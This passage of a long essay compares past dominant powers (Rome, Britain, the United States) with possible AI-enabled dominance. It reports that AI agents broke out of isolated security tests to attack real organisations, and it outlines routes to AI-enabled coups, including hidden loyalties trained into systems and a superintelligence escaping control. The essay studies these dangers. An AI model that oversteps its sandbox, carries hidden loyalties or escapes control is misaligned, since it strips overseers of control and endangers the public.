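The early years of Bretton Woods resemble this model, in which the hegemon pays and small countries benefit. The United States gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants between 1948 and 1952 and accepted European and Japanese goods even when their governments had promoted these exports with special incentives. Although Britain was exhausted by war and dependent on American loans, it secured the right to devalue in certain circumstances and to control capital flows. The United States prevailed on the issue that could have been most expensive for it. Under the British plan, it might have had to finance up to $23 billion of other countries' purchases, but the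 final agreement limited its contribution to $2.75 billion.

By the mid-1960s, foreign governments held more dollars than the United States had gold to exchange for them. Several of these governments helped the United States defend the official price of gold, and between late 1967 and March 1968 they jointly sold $3 billion of gold, $2.2 billion of it from the United States. France complained that Americans were using the dollar's special position to buy up foreign companies and pay for the war in Vietnam, and Eichengreen thinks the complaint had some merit.

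President Nixon ended the US promise to exchange dollars for gold in August 1971 without consulting his allies. His Treasury secretary, John Connally, told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem". That December the leading economies agreed to raise the official price of gold from $35 an ounce to $38, so the dollars in foreign central banks lost about 8 percent of their value in gold. West Germany had promised in 1967 not to exchange its dollars, largely because it wanted American troops to stay. France had exchanged many of its dollars, so West Germany, the more cooperative ally, took the larger loss.

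### The campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best example of a hegemon doing good at its own expense. British ships had taken more than three million enslaved people from Africa before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. It paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the trade, kept a naval squadron off West Africa and searched foreign ships for captives.

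In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year between 1808 and 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Rich countries today spend about a third of 1 percent of their income on foreign aid. The estimate covers much more than the navy, since it includes economic losses. British colonies that could no longer import slaves, and later had to free the ones they held, lost business to Cuba and Brazil, and British households paid more for sugar. In the 1830s the government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

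The Royal Navy freed roughly 150,000 captives, compared with about three million whom traders shipped from Africa after 1807. Direct pressure on governments probably achieved more. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and destroyed slave ships. Brazil banned the trade that September, and within about two years the trade to Brazil had almost stopped. Although Britain was the strongest naval power in the world, it needed American cooperation to end the trade to Cuba, which lasted until the 1860s partly because the United States refused to let the Royal Navy search ships under the American flag. The United States agreed to searches in 1862, during its own war over slavery.

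The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery only once the sugar colonies were no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still highly profitable in 1807, and most historians now think he was right about that. Kaufmann and Pape attributed the campaign to domestic politics. Its most committed supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as a sin that corrupted their own society. They were a minority, but governments often needed their votes because the main parties were so evenly matched.

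If that is right, the Africans whom Britain rescued owed their freedom to a religious minority's bargaining power in the British Parliament. The Africans themselves had no power to make Britain start or continue the campaign. A dominant state whose rulers did not need votes might still have acted, but it would have been under no pressure to do so.

### Opium and famine

British voters did much less for China. The government of British India controlled opium production in Bengal and sold the drug to merchants, who smuggled it into China. Opium brought in roughly a seventh of that government's revenue in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 20,000 chests of the drug, and Britain sent a fleet in response. The House of Commons debated the war in April 1840, and the British government survived by nine votes.

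After losing the First Opium War, China gave up Hong Kong in 1842, opened five ports and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. It legalized opium imports during a second war, in which France fought on Britain's side. The United States and France had already obtained access to the Chinese ports by treaty in 1844 without fighting in the first war. An open China was therefore almost a public good for Western merchants, and China paid for it. The historian Rolf Bauer has argued that many of the Indian peasants who grew the poppies also lost money on the crop.

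Far more people died in India's famines. Mike Davis's *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) collected estimates of 12 to 29 million deaths in the famines from 1876 to 1902. Drought triggered these famines, but government policy affected how many people died. When the harvest failed in Bihar in 1873–74, the official in charge, Richard Temple, imported rice from Burma and very few people starved. His superiors criticized the expense. In southern India three years later, he tried to limit laborers on relief projects to a pound of grain a day while Indian grain exports continued, and the famine of 1876–78 killed at least five million people.

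Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel give much larger figures. They estimated that India had about 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920, and suggested in a widely read 2022 article that something like 100 million people died prematurely between 1881 and 1920. Excess deaths are those above the number that would have occurred at a chosen baseline death rate, and the total depends heavily on that choice.

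The figure of 50 million excess deaths uses India's death rate in the 1880s, about 37 per thousand people a year, as its baseline. Sullivan and Hickel also tried a baseline of about 27 per thousand, an estimate for England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. India's population averaged around 290 million, so lowering the baseline by 10 per thousand adds about 2.9 million excess deaths a year, or 116 million over forty years, for a total of about 165 million. Nobody knows India's death rate before British rule, so the evidence cannot establish which baseline is right.

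The cause of the deaths is also disputed. Roughly half of the 50 million died from two diseases: the influenza of 1918, which killed perhaps 14 to 18 million people in India, and plague, which killed around 10 million in the years from 1896. Poverty and hunger made these diseases deadlier, but influenza would have reached India under any government. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy blames the famines mainly on India's climate and on how little officials knew, and notes that famines became rarer as railways spread. Yet about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when railways were already widespread.

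The totals of 100 million and more are too uncertain to rely on. The evidence is much stronger that British officials could have saved millions of people at moderate cost, since Temple had shown how in Bihar.

### What Rome took from its provinces

Rome's provinces paid taxes on land and people, while Italy paid no land tax for more than four centuries after 167 BC. Grain from Egypt and North Africa fed the city of Rome, where about 200,000 men received a free ration under Augustus. Most of the tax money went to the army. Taxes were fairly low overall, perhaps 5 to 7 percent of the empire's output by one modern estimate. The historian Keith Hopkins argued that they encouraged trade, because provinces had to sell goods to earn the coins they owed.

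Provincials who kept their freedom and lived far from the frontier may have found this tolerable. The people Rome enslaved fared far worse. Ancient writers report that Roman soldiers enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, in north-western Greece, in 167 BC alone. Slaves made up perhaps a tenth of the empire's population under the first emperors. They lived under the same peace as everyone else, but it strengthened their owners' hold over them.

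Bones provide evidence about people who left no writing. In December 2025 Rebecca Pitt published research in the journal *Antiquity* on more than 600 skeletons of women and young children from southern and central England, dating from before and after the Roman conquest. She found more signs of poor health in Roman towns, which she linked to crowding, pollution and limited access to resources. Skeletons from the countryside, where most people lived, showed much less change, so the conquest may have left the typical Briton's health about the same. But much of what matters can't be seen in a skeleton, including any disease that kills too quickly to mark the bone.

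Roman prosperity also produced a public bad, a harm no one could avoid. Smelting silver released large amounts of lead into the air. Joseph McConnell and colleagues used lead in Arctic ice to estimate in 2025 that this pollution lowered average IQ across the empire by 2 or 3 points. It would have affected people who never used silver coins as much as those who grew rich on them.

### How much an elite can take

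Low taxes in a poor society can still take most of what people can spare. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), by Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, introduced a way to measure this. It uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it.

A very poor society cannot have a Gini coefficient close to 1, because people who receive less than they need to survive will die. Inequality is at its sustainable maximum when nearly everyone lives at subsistence and a tiny elite takes the rest of the income. If the average income is *a* times subsistence, ordinary people then receive 1/*a* of all income and the elite receives (*a* − 1)/*a*. When the elite is a negligible part of the population, the Gini coefficient equals the elite's share of income, so the highest possible Gini coefficient is also (*a* − 1)/*a*.

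When *a* is 2, the ceiling is 0.5, so a society with a Gini of 0.4 has 80 percent of the highest possible inequality. This percentage is its extraction ratio. When *a* is 100, the ceiling is 0.99, and the same Gini gives an extraction ratio of about 40 percent.

| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
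| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 113% |
| British India, 1947 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 97% |

Rome's inequality was lower than England's in 1688, but its elite took a larger share of the income above subsistence. In British India the elite took nearly all of it. The Mughal figure is more than the whole surplus, which no elite can keep taking, so the estimates of income or subsistence are probably somewhat off. The other rows rest on similar guesswork. The Mughal figure also suggests that extreme extraction in India began before British rule, but the measure covers only income that people in India received and leaves out money that went to Britain.

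As a society grows richer, generosity takes a much smaller share of its elite's income. Suppose everyone outside the elite lives at subsistence, and the elite wants to double everyone else's income. This would take all of the elite's income if the society's average income were twice subsistence, but only about 1 percent if the average were a hundred times subsistence. A ruler made rich by AI could therefore make everyone comfortable by giving up a small share of income.

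But the ceiling on extraction has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.99, and the formula does not determine how far below it a society will be. The elite in the rich society could give everyone ten times the subsistence income and still keep 90 percent of the total, or it could leave everyone at subsistence and keep 99 percent. Abundance does not ensure generosity. Britain was among the richest countries in the world in 1877 and could easily have fed southern India, but it did not.

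### Medicine at the giver's will

The United States has shown that generosity can cost little. President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, in 2003, when HIV drugs were keeping people alive in rich countries and hardly anyone in Africa could get them. The US government credits the programme with saving about 25 million lives. The programme has cost more than $110 billion, or roughly $4,400 for each of those lives.

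That total comes from models of what would have happened without PEPFAR, and other donors or African governments might have filled some of the gap. Eran Bendavid and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2012 by comparing death rates in African countries with and without the programme's main support. They estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths in nine countries between 2004 and 2008.

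Like the campaign against the slave trade, PEPFAR owed much to religious voters in the dominant country, since American evangelicals were among its strongest supporters. But it was far cheaper, at about $7 billion a year, or some 0.02 percent of American national income, against the 1.8 percent that Kaufmann and Pape estimate for Britain. The British figure includes economic losses as well as spending, so comparing the two overstates the gap.

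PEPFAR's low cost did not protect it. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid. PEPFAR was then supporting treatment for about 20 million people, who have to take HIV drugs for life because the virus returns if they stop. The administration soon allowed most treatment to resume, but clinics had already closed and many prevention programmes ended. USAID, which ran much of the work, shut down that July.

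UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, projected about four million additional deaths by 2029 if American funding for HIV stopped permanently. Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the cuts across all of USAID's work could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8 to 20 million. Both forecasts assume that the cuts last and that no one makes up for them. Congress has since protected some of the HIV funding, so AIDS deaths may be lower than UNAIDS projected.

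PEPFAR did enormous good even if the worst forecasts come true. A patient in Zambia was better off in 2015 with American medicine than without it. But she had no vote in the United States and no treaty to appeal to, and her government had left much of her care to a foreign donor. Some people died when the United States cut that aid, which illustrates Pettit's objection to living at the mercy of even a kind master.

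### Access to AI

One trained AI system can serve millions of people, but whoever runs it can refuse service to any of them, so access is a club good. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download one and the developer cannot take back the copies. Users still need chips to run the model, and they have no right to the next version.

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name refers to Pax Romana, Pax Americana and silica, the source of silicon. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

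Most of these countries have something the United States wants. Japan makes chip materials, South Korea makes memory chips, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have money and energy. This roughly fits the model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), in which a leading state decides how much its partners must contribute and whether it is worth the effort to shut out countries that contribute nothing. A very strong leader tends to form a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a weaker one accepts a broader coalition and asks less of its members. If the model is right, a larger American lead in AI would mean fewer countries in the club.

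AI computing power is already concentrated in very few countries. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work large groups of AI chips can do together. China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had about 10 percent. Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to control part of the supply chain or to do well by using AI widely, even if others invent it. Segal doubts that either strategy will be enough if the best systems stay extremely expensive and begin to improve themselves.

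Washington has already shown how it might ration access. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that let eighteen close allies buy as many advanced AI chips as they liked, set limits for most other countries, and allowed practically no sales to China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes. Poland faced a limit even though it was a NATO member that hosted American troops. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. Within four months, two American administrations had made opposite decisions about Poland's access, and Poland had no control over either.

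Segal warns that companies, too, could deny weaker states data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over tax or the regulation of online content. Governments can also try to make companies cut off access. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft software with a German alternative.

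The court could leave because it had an alternative, and what any club can demand of its members depends on the alternatives they have. If American AI is worth 100 to a country and a free Chinese model is worth 70, the United States can demand at most 30 in return, in money, votes at the United Nations or military bases. If the American lead grows until the alternative is worth only 10, the United States can demand up to 90. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around the American system may have to give up more than 100, because losing access would now leave it worse off than if it had never joined.

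## What held dominant powers back, and whether AI would remove it

A country that can buy its software elsewhere limits what the seller can charge. Past dominant powers faced other limits, which they had not chosen and could not lift as easily as they could break a promise of restraint. They needed soldiers who would follow orders, foreigners who would help them rule and voters who would keep paying. News reached them late, some of their enemies could hit back, and their own agents often ignored them.

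| Restraint | A case where it worked | What AI would have to do to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse | Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Fight, administer and produce without them |
| Rule abroad needs local helpers and bases | Indian sailors mutinied in 1946, and Britain left the next year | Police and govern a country from outside |
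| People at home stop supporting a war | The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 | Make occupation almost free |
| Distance and poor information | London could not direct its generals in America in 1777 | Watch everyone and understand what they are doing |
| Other states can retaliate | No one has invaded North Korea since it got nuclear weapons | Find or stop almost every nuclear weapon |
| Agents disobey | Roman guards killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41 | Obey reliably |

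### Soldiers who would not shoot

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow, but crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The security service's elite Alpha unit, a few hundred men, would not attack the crowd to storm the building. The coup collapsed within three days, even though its leaders ran nearly every institution they needed.

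Taxpayers have also refused to fund military power. In 1816, the year after Waterloo, the British government wanted to keep its wartime income tax, but the House of Commons voted it down by 238 to 201, and ministers had to cut the army and navy.

Anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed many other people to fight, run the government and do the work that pays for it all, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because a ruler whose AI systems and robots could do these jobs would no longer have to persuade people to do them.

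They describe three ways this might happen. The head of a government or company could build a workforce of AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone could secretly train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and ministries later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons.

Copies of one AI system would also tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs a hundred officers to obey, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If a hundred copies of one AI model replaced them, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing but all deciding alike, the chance would be 95 percent. The example exaggerates the difference, because soldiers watch one another and often obey or refuse together, but a plotter using AI would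 still depend on far fewer independent decisions.

The dominant party might then be a faction or a company rather than a nation, as Katzke and Futerman also feared. Theories of hegemony treat the leading state as a single actor whose people share in its success. That assumption was never quite true of Rome or Britain, and it could be completely false under AI-secured dominance.

The main reason for doubt is that people would have to build the machines before the machines could replace anyone. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), James Fearon argues that an AI system might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small disagreements. Until robots can do that work too, a ruler needs engineers, electricians and truck drivers, who can strike.

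This gives people time, but they may not use it. Soldiers in 1991 could see whom they were being told to attack. A technician installing software in an army depot in 2030 will have much less reason to refuse, because no one will have done anything wrong yet.

### Helpers and bases abroad

Britain ruled more than 300 million Indians with about a thousand senior civil servants, many of them Indian by the end. Hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did most of the work. The historian Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that European empires generally depended on such collaborators and ended when they ran out of them.

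In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British officials began to doubt whether they could count on Indian forces to put down a revolt. Britain left in August 1947. It was also nearly bankrupt, faced a mass independence movement and had a Labour government that favoured leaving, so historians disagree about how much the mutiny mattered. But without Indian troops, Britain would have had to hold India with British troops, and it did not have enough.

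A hegemon that does not govern other countries still needs access to their land. Turkey's refusal in 2003 to let US troops invade Iraq from its territory made the invasion harder. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new agreement on the US base at Subic Bay, and the US Navy left the next year, giving up one of its largest overseas bases.

AI could do much of what collaborators did. It can already translate, keep records and search recordings, and drones can strike from far away. In July 2022, eleven months after the last American troops left Afghanistan, an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul.

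However, killing one man is much easier than running a city. Local officials knew who owned which field and who had influence in a village, and their presence made imperial rule look less foreign. Drones also need an airfield and a route through someone's airspace. For now, AI has increased America's need for allies, because the country still depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips.

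A dominant power would need a great many helpers to tax foreigners or change how they lived. If it wanted only to stop other countries from building certain weapons, it might manage with satellites, inspectors and the threat of a missile. AI would help most with this narrower aim.

### The price of staying in Afghanistan

Public opinion pushed Britain into its campaign against the slave trade, and it can also end a war. In Afghanistan the United States had satellites, armed drones and complete control of the air, and the Taliban had none of these. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011. More than 2,400 American troops died over the whole war, which cost about $2.3 trillion by Brown University's estimate. When President Biden announced in April 2021 that the remaining troops would leave, most Americans agreed with him. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before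 the evacuation had finished.

In a 2026 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, called both that war and Vietnam unambiguous defeats for a country with unquestionable technological dominance. He said that such dominance does not translate straightforwardly into political control.

Cheap machine labour might have changed the American decision to leave Afghanistan. The RAND analyst James Quinlivan's rule of thumb is that pacifying a hostile country takes about 20 people for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 600,000 for 30 million Afghans. An American soldier there cost roughly $1 million a year, so an all-American force would have cost $600 billion a year, close to the entire defence budget at the time. If a machine could do a soldier's job for $20,000 a year, the annual bill would be $12 billion and no Americans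 would die. Few voters would notice such a war, and a president could continue it for decades.

The last years of the actual war are some evidence against this. No Americans died in combat in Afghanistan from February 2020 until the bombing at Kabul airport in August 2021, and only about 2,500 troops remained when Biden decided to withdraw. The United States left anyway, because two presidents in a row had concluded that it would achieve little by staying. But the lack of combat deaths was partly because the Taliban had mostly stopped attacking Americans in return for a promise of withdrawal.

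Machines would do less about the other cause of defeat. On paper the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, but many were names that commanders had invented to collect their pay, and some of the real ones saw no reason to die for a government they thought corrupt. Robots would not have deserted, so they could probably have kept the Taliban out of Kabul. But they could not have made Afghans trust the government, or freely pursued Taliban leaders into Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

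Cheap machine labour might let a dominant power hold a hostile capital indefinitely without winning over the population. Whether that counts as control depends on what the power needs from the people there. The United States wanted Afghans to build a working state, but a power that wanted only obedience could accept much less cooperation.

AI might also weaken opposition at home by changing what voters believe. Fearon thinks it fanciful that any ruler could quickly get a huge majority to accept whatever the ruler wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who want to stop a war have to organise, and distrust makes that hard.

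### What rulers could not see

Edmund Burke warned the House of Commons in 1775 about the ocean between Britain and its American colonies: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution." Two years later General John Burgoyne marched south from Canada, hoping for help from General William Howe in New York. Howe sailed to capture Philadelphia instead. He was already in Chesapeake Bay with his fleet in August when he received a letter from London urging him to finish in time to help Burgoyne. Burgoyne surrendered nearly 6,000 troops at Saratoga in October, and France entered the war on the American side.

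The telegraph ended most such delays in the nineteenth century, but rulers still had trouble learning what their subjects thought. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, but it could not prevent that year's revolution. One of its problems, which AI could fix, was that it collected more information than its officers could use. Winter-Levy says American intelligence agencies probably already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can digest. A government with enough computing power could use AI to search every phone call in the country for signs of a strike.

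Some things would stay hidden from any computer. Fearon gives the example of a general who decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private. No machine can predict his choice before he gives the order, because it can't get the information it would need. Fearon thinks no one will be able to forecast individual wars and uprisings either, because they depend on so many unseen interactions. People also change what they say when they know a machine is listening. Fearon cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which roughly implies that no procedure can guarantee that people reveal what they really want in every collective decision.

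Close observation can also mislead. On 29 August 2021 American forces followed a Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing a bomb, and hit the car with a missile. The strike killed the driver, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Errors like this limit a ruler who cares about them. A ruler willing to punish innocent people could govern with much less accurate information, since the aim would be to frighten everyone and not only to catch the guilty. AI surveillance may therefore be good enough for a cruel ruler long before it is accurate enough for one who wants to avoid punishing the innocent.

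### Rivals that can hit back

The threat of nuclear retaliation is probably the strongest restraint on any state that wants to dominate the others. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence matters more to the AI race than AGI does. They reason that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives AGI, and that everyone is in grave danger, whoever wins, if AGI breaks it.

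North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and American pressure has not made it give up its bombs. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than foreign governments care about removing him, so he can outbid them.

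Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can still retaliate after being attacked, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the interview with Winter-Levy, lists three ways an attacker could remove it: destroying all the country's nuclear weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", cutting the communications that carry the order to launch, or shooting down the missiles.

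#### Finding the weapons

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead could find an opponent's submarines. Its AI systems would do most of the engineering, so it could afford huge fleets of satellites. Some would use radar to look for the surface wakes of moving submarines. Others would use lasers, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. The same radar satellites could track the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

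A country trying to hide its nuclear forces has many cheap countermeasures. It can play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers, jam the sensors or keep its submarines in waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't reach them. Missile trucks can move at night under netting and among decoys. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

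From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though it could never track them all. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which made them easier to find.

A rough calculation shows how even a very reliable first strike could fail. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys each with a probability of 99 percent. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If missile defences then stop 90 percent of the survivors, each original warhead has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that none gets through is 74 percent. Good defences could therefore make up for an imperfect strike, as Pimpale says, but the attacker would still run about a one in four risk of losing at least one city. The real risk would be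 hard to estimate because failures come in groups. If an entire class of submarine could evade the attacker's sensors, hundreds of warheads might survive.

#### Stopping the missiles

A defender has less than half an hour to stop an intercontinental missile and must tell real warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

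Pimpale bases his reply on what each side pays. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win that contest.

That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost the same as a missile and far more than most decoys. Even the tenfold fall is ambitious. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that it could, such as satellite instruments that sell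 for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars of hardware.

Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because bombs can arrive by other routes. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a small nuclear device might travel the same way.

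Cutting off the order to launch may not be much easier, even though AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and countries prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leadership was gone.

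#### What would have to be true for deterrence to fail

For a lead in AI to defeat a major nuclear power, several things would have to be true together:

- The leading state could find almost every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden weapon at the same moment, or stop the order to retaliate from reaching them.
- It could stop nearly all the weapons that survived, including any that came by sea or were already inside the country.
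- It could do this before its rivals added enough decoys, warheads and backup communications to make the plan fail.
- Its leaders would trust a plan that no one could test in advance, and would be willing to kill a very large number of people.

Pimpale thinks the last of these could become easier to meet. Very accurate missiles can destroy a silo with a much smaller bomb, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Rivals who believed a country could do this might also give way before it fired anything. Governments also disagree about how much safety is enough. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and on that view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

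Most of the specialists doubt that the conditions will hold. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon relies on, that combining so many imperfect signals in time may be beyond any computer, and that AI will help with hiding and deception as well as detection. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming manuscript by Coates also finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, because its holder would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions.

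The doubters' case is weakest if AI improves very suddenly. A rival would see thousands of new satellites going up and could respond, but it might not notice if the leader became much better at interpreting data it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that a very fast jump could change their conclusion, though they expect armies and governments to adopt new technology far more slowly than laboratories invent it. Fearon thinks his argument holds however soon AGI comes, except that he has no defence to offer against an AI that could control people's minds. He adds that nobody should race to build such an AI, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

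Deterrence may also survive but become more dangerous. Countries that fear for their weapons may build more of them, drive missile trucks faster or let junior officers decide when to launch, and each makes an accident more likely. Fear of falling permanently behind is also the main motive for preventive war.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations do not, and many of them have no nuclear ally. Fearon's argument leaves open the possibility that AI would make it much easier to seize territory from them. Even a nuclear state can threaten nuclear war only over something worth risking its own destruction, such as its survival, and hardly over a trade rule. If the doubters are right, a country with a large AI lead could not conquer Russia or China, but it might still dominate most of the world. Nuclear weapons would also not protect Americans or Chinese people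 if their own government, or a faction within it, turned AI against them.

### Agents with plans of their own

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and sometimes replaced him. In AD 41 some of its officers murdered Caligula, whose cruelty had frightened much of the Roman elite, and the Guard put his uncle Claudius on the throne. In 193 its soldiers killed Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and sold the empire to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who lasted about nine weeks. The Guard limited how badly an emperor could treat the people near him, but it was just as dangerous to an emperor who attempted reform.

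Agents far from the capital could disobey more easily, and they often did so to gain more land. The East India Company governed much of India on Britain's behalf. In 1784 Parliament declared that conquest there was "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Between 1798 and 1805 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered Mysore and took large territories from the Marathas. A letter from London took about half a year to arrive, so he could finish a campaign before orders against it reached him. The Company's directors eventually grew alarmed at the cost and recalled him, but Britain kept most of the land, and the people he conquered would have been better off if he had obeyed.

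A ruler whose machines always obeyed would have no Praetorian Guard to fear. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems follow instructions, and this restraint could disappear if they succeed. Events in 2026 suggest that they have not succeeded yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests that should have kept the agents isolated. In OpenAI's case, many agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

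This disobedience was closer to Wellesley's than to that of the troops in Moscow, because the agents went beyond their task and the troops refused theirs. Overstepping orders does not protect anyone from the person who gave them. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, and an army of such systems might be harder to misuse than a human one. But a developer who is planning a coup can leave out that training.

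Agents who exceed their authority far enough may end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", the ruler at the top of the new order. The Praetorians sold the throne instead of abolishing it because they needed an emperor to pay them and to command obedience in the provinces. AI systems that already ran the army, the ministries and the factories would not need a human ruler for either purpose.

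A ruler who replaces people with machines would be more likely to lose control of the machines, because the officers and officials he dismissed might have noticed when they stopped obeying. To be safe from his machines, he would have to keep some people who could switch them off, and those people could also refuse his orders.

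## How long dominance lasts and what permanence would change

Rome and Britain both lost their primacy, and the American lead has shrunk since about 2000. Most explanations of decline cite both the rising cost of staying ahead and the spread of the leader's methods to its rivals. AI might weaken both causes, and a dominant power's mistakes could then last far longer than any past empire's.

### Why earlier leaders fell behind

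Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* that a leading state's costs tend to grow faster than its income. Rivals copy its weapons and production methods without paying to invent them, so it has to spend more to keep the same advantage. Its people also get used to prosperity, consume more and invest less. If a state's income grows by 2 percent a year, and the cost of defending its position starts at a tenth of that income and grows by 4 percent a year, the cost will take up more than a quarter of its income after fifty years.

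Rome had both problems. The emperor Caracalla raised soldiers' pay by about half in the 210s, and he and his successors paid for the army partly by putting less silver in the coins. By 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 percent silver. Rome's neighbours had also learned from fighting it, trading with it and serving in its army. Alaric, the Gothic king who sacked Rome in 410, had commanded Gothic troops for Rome.

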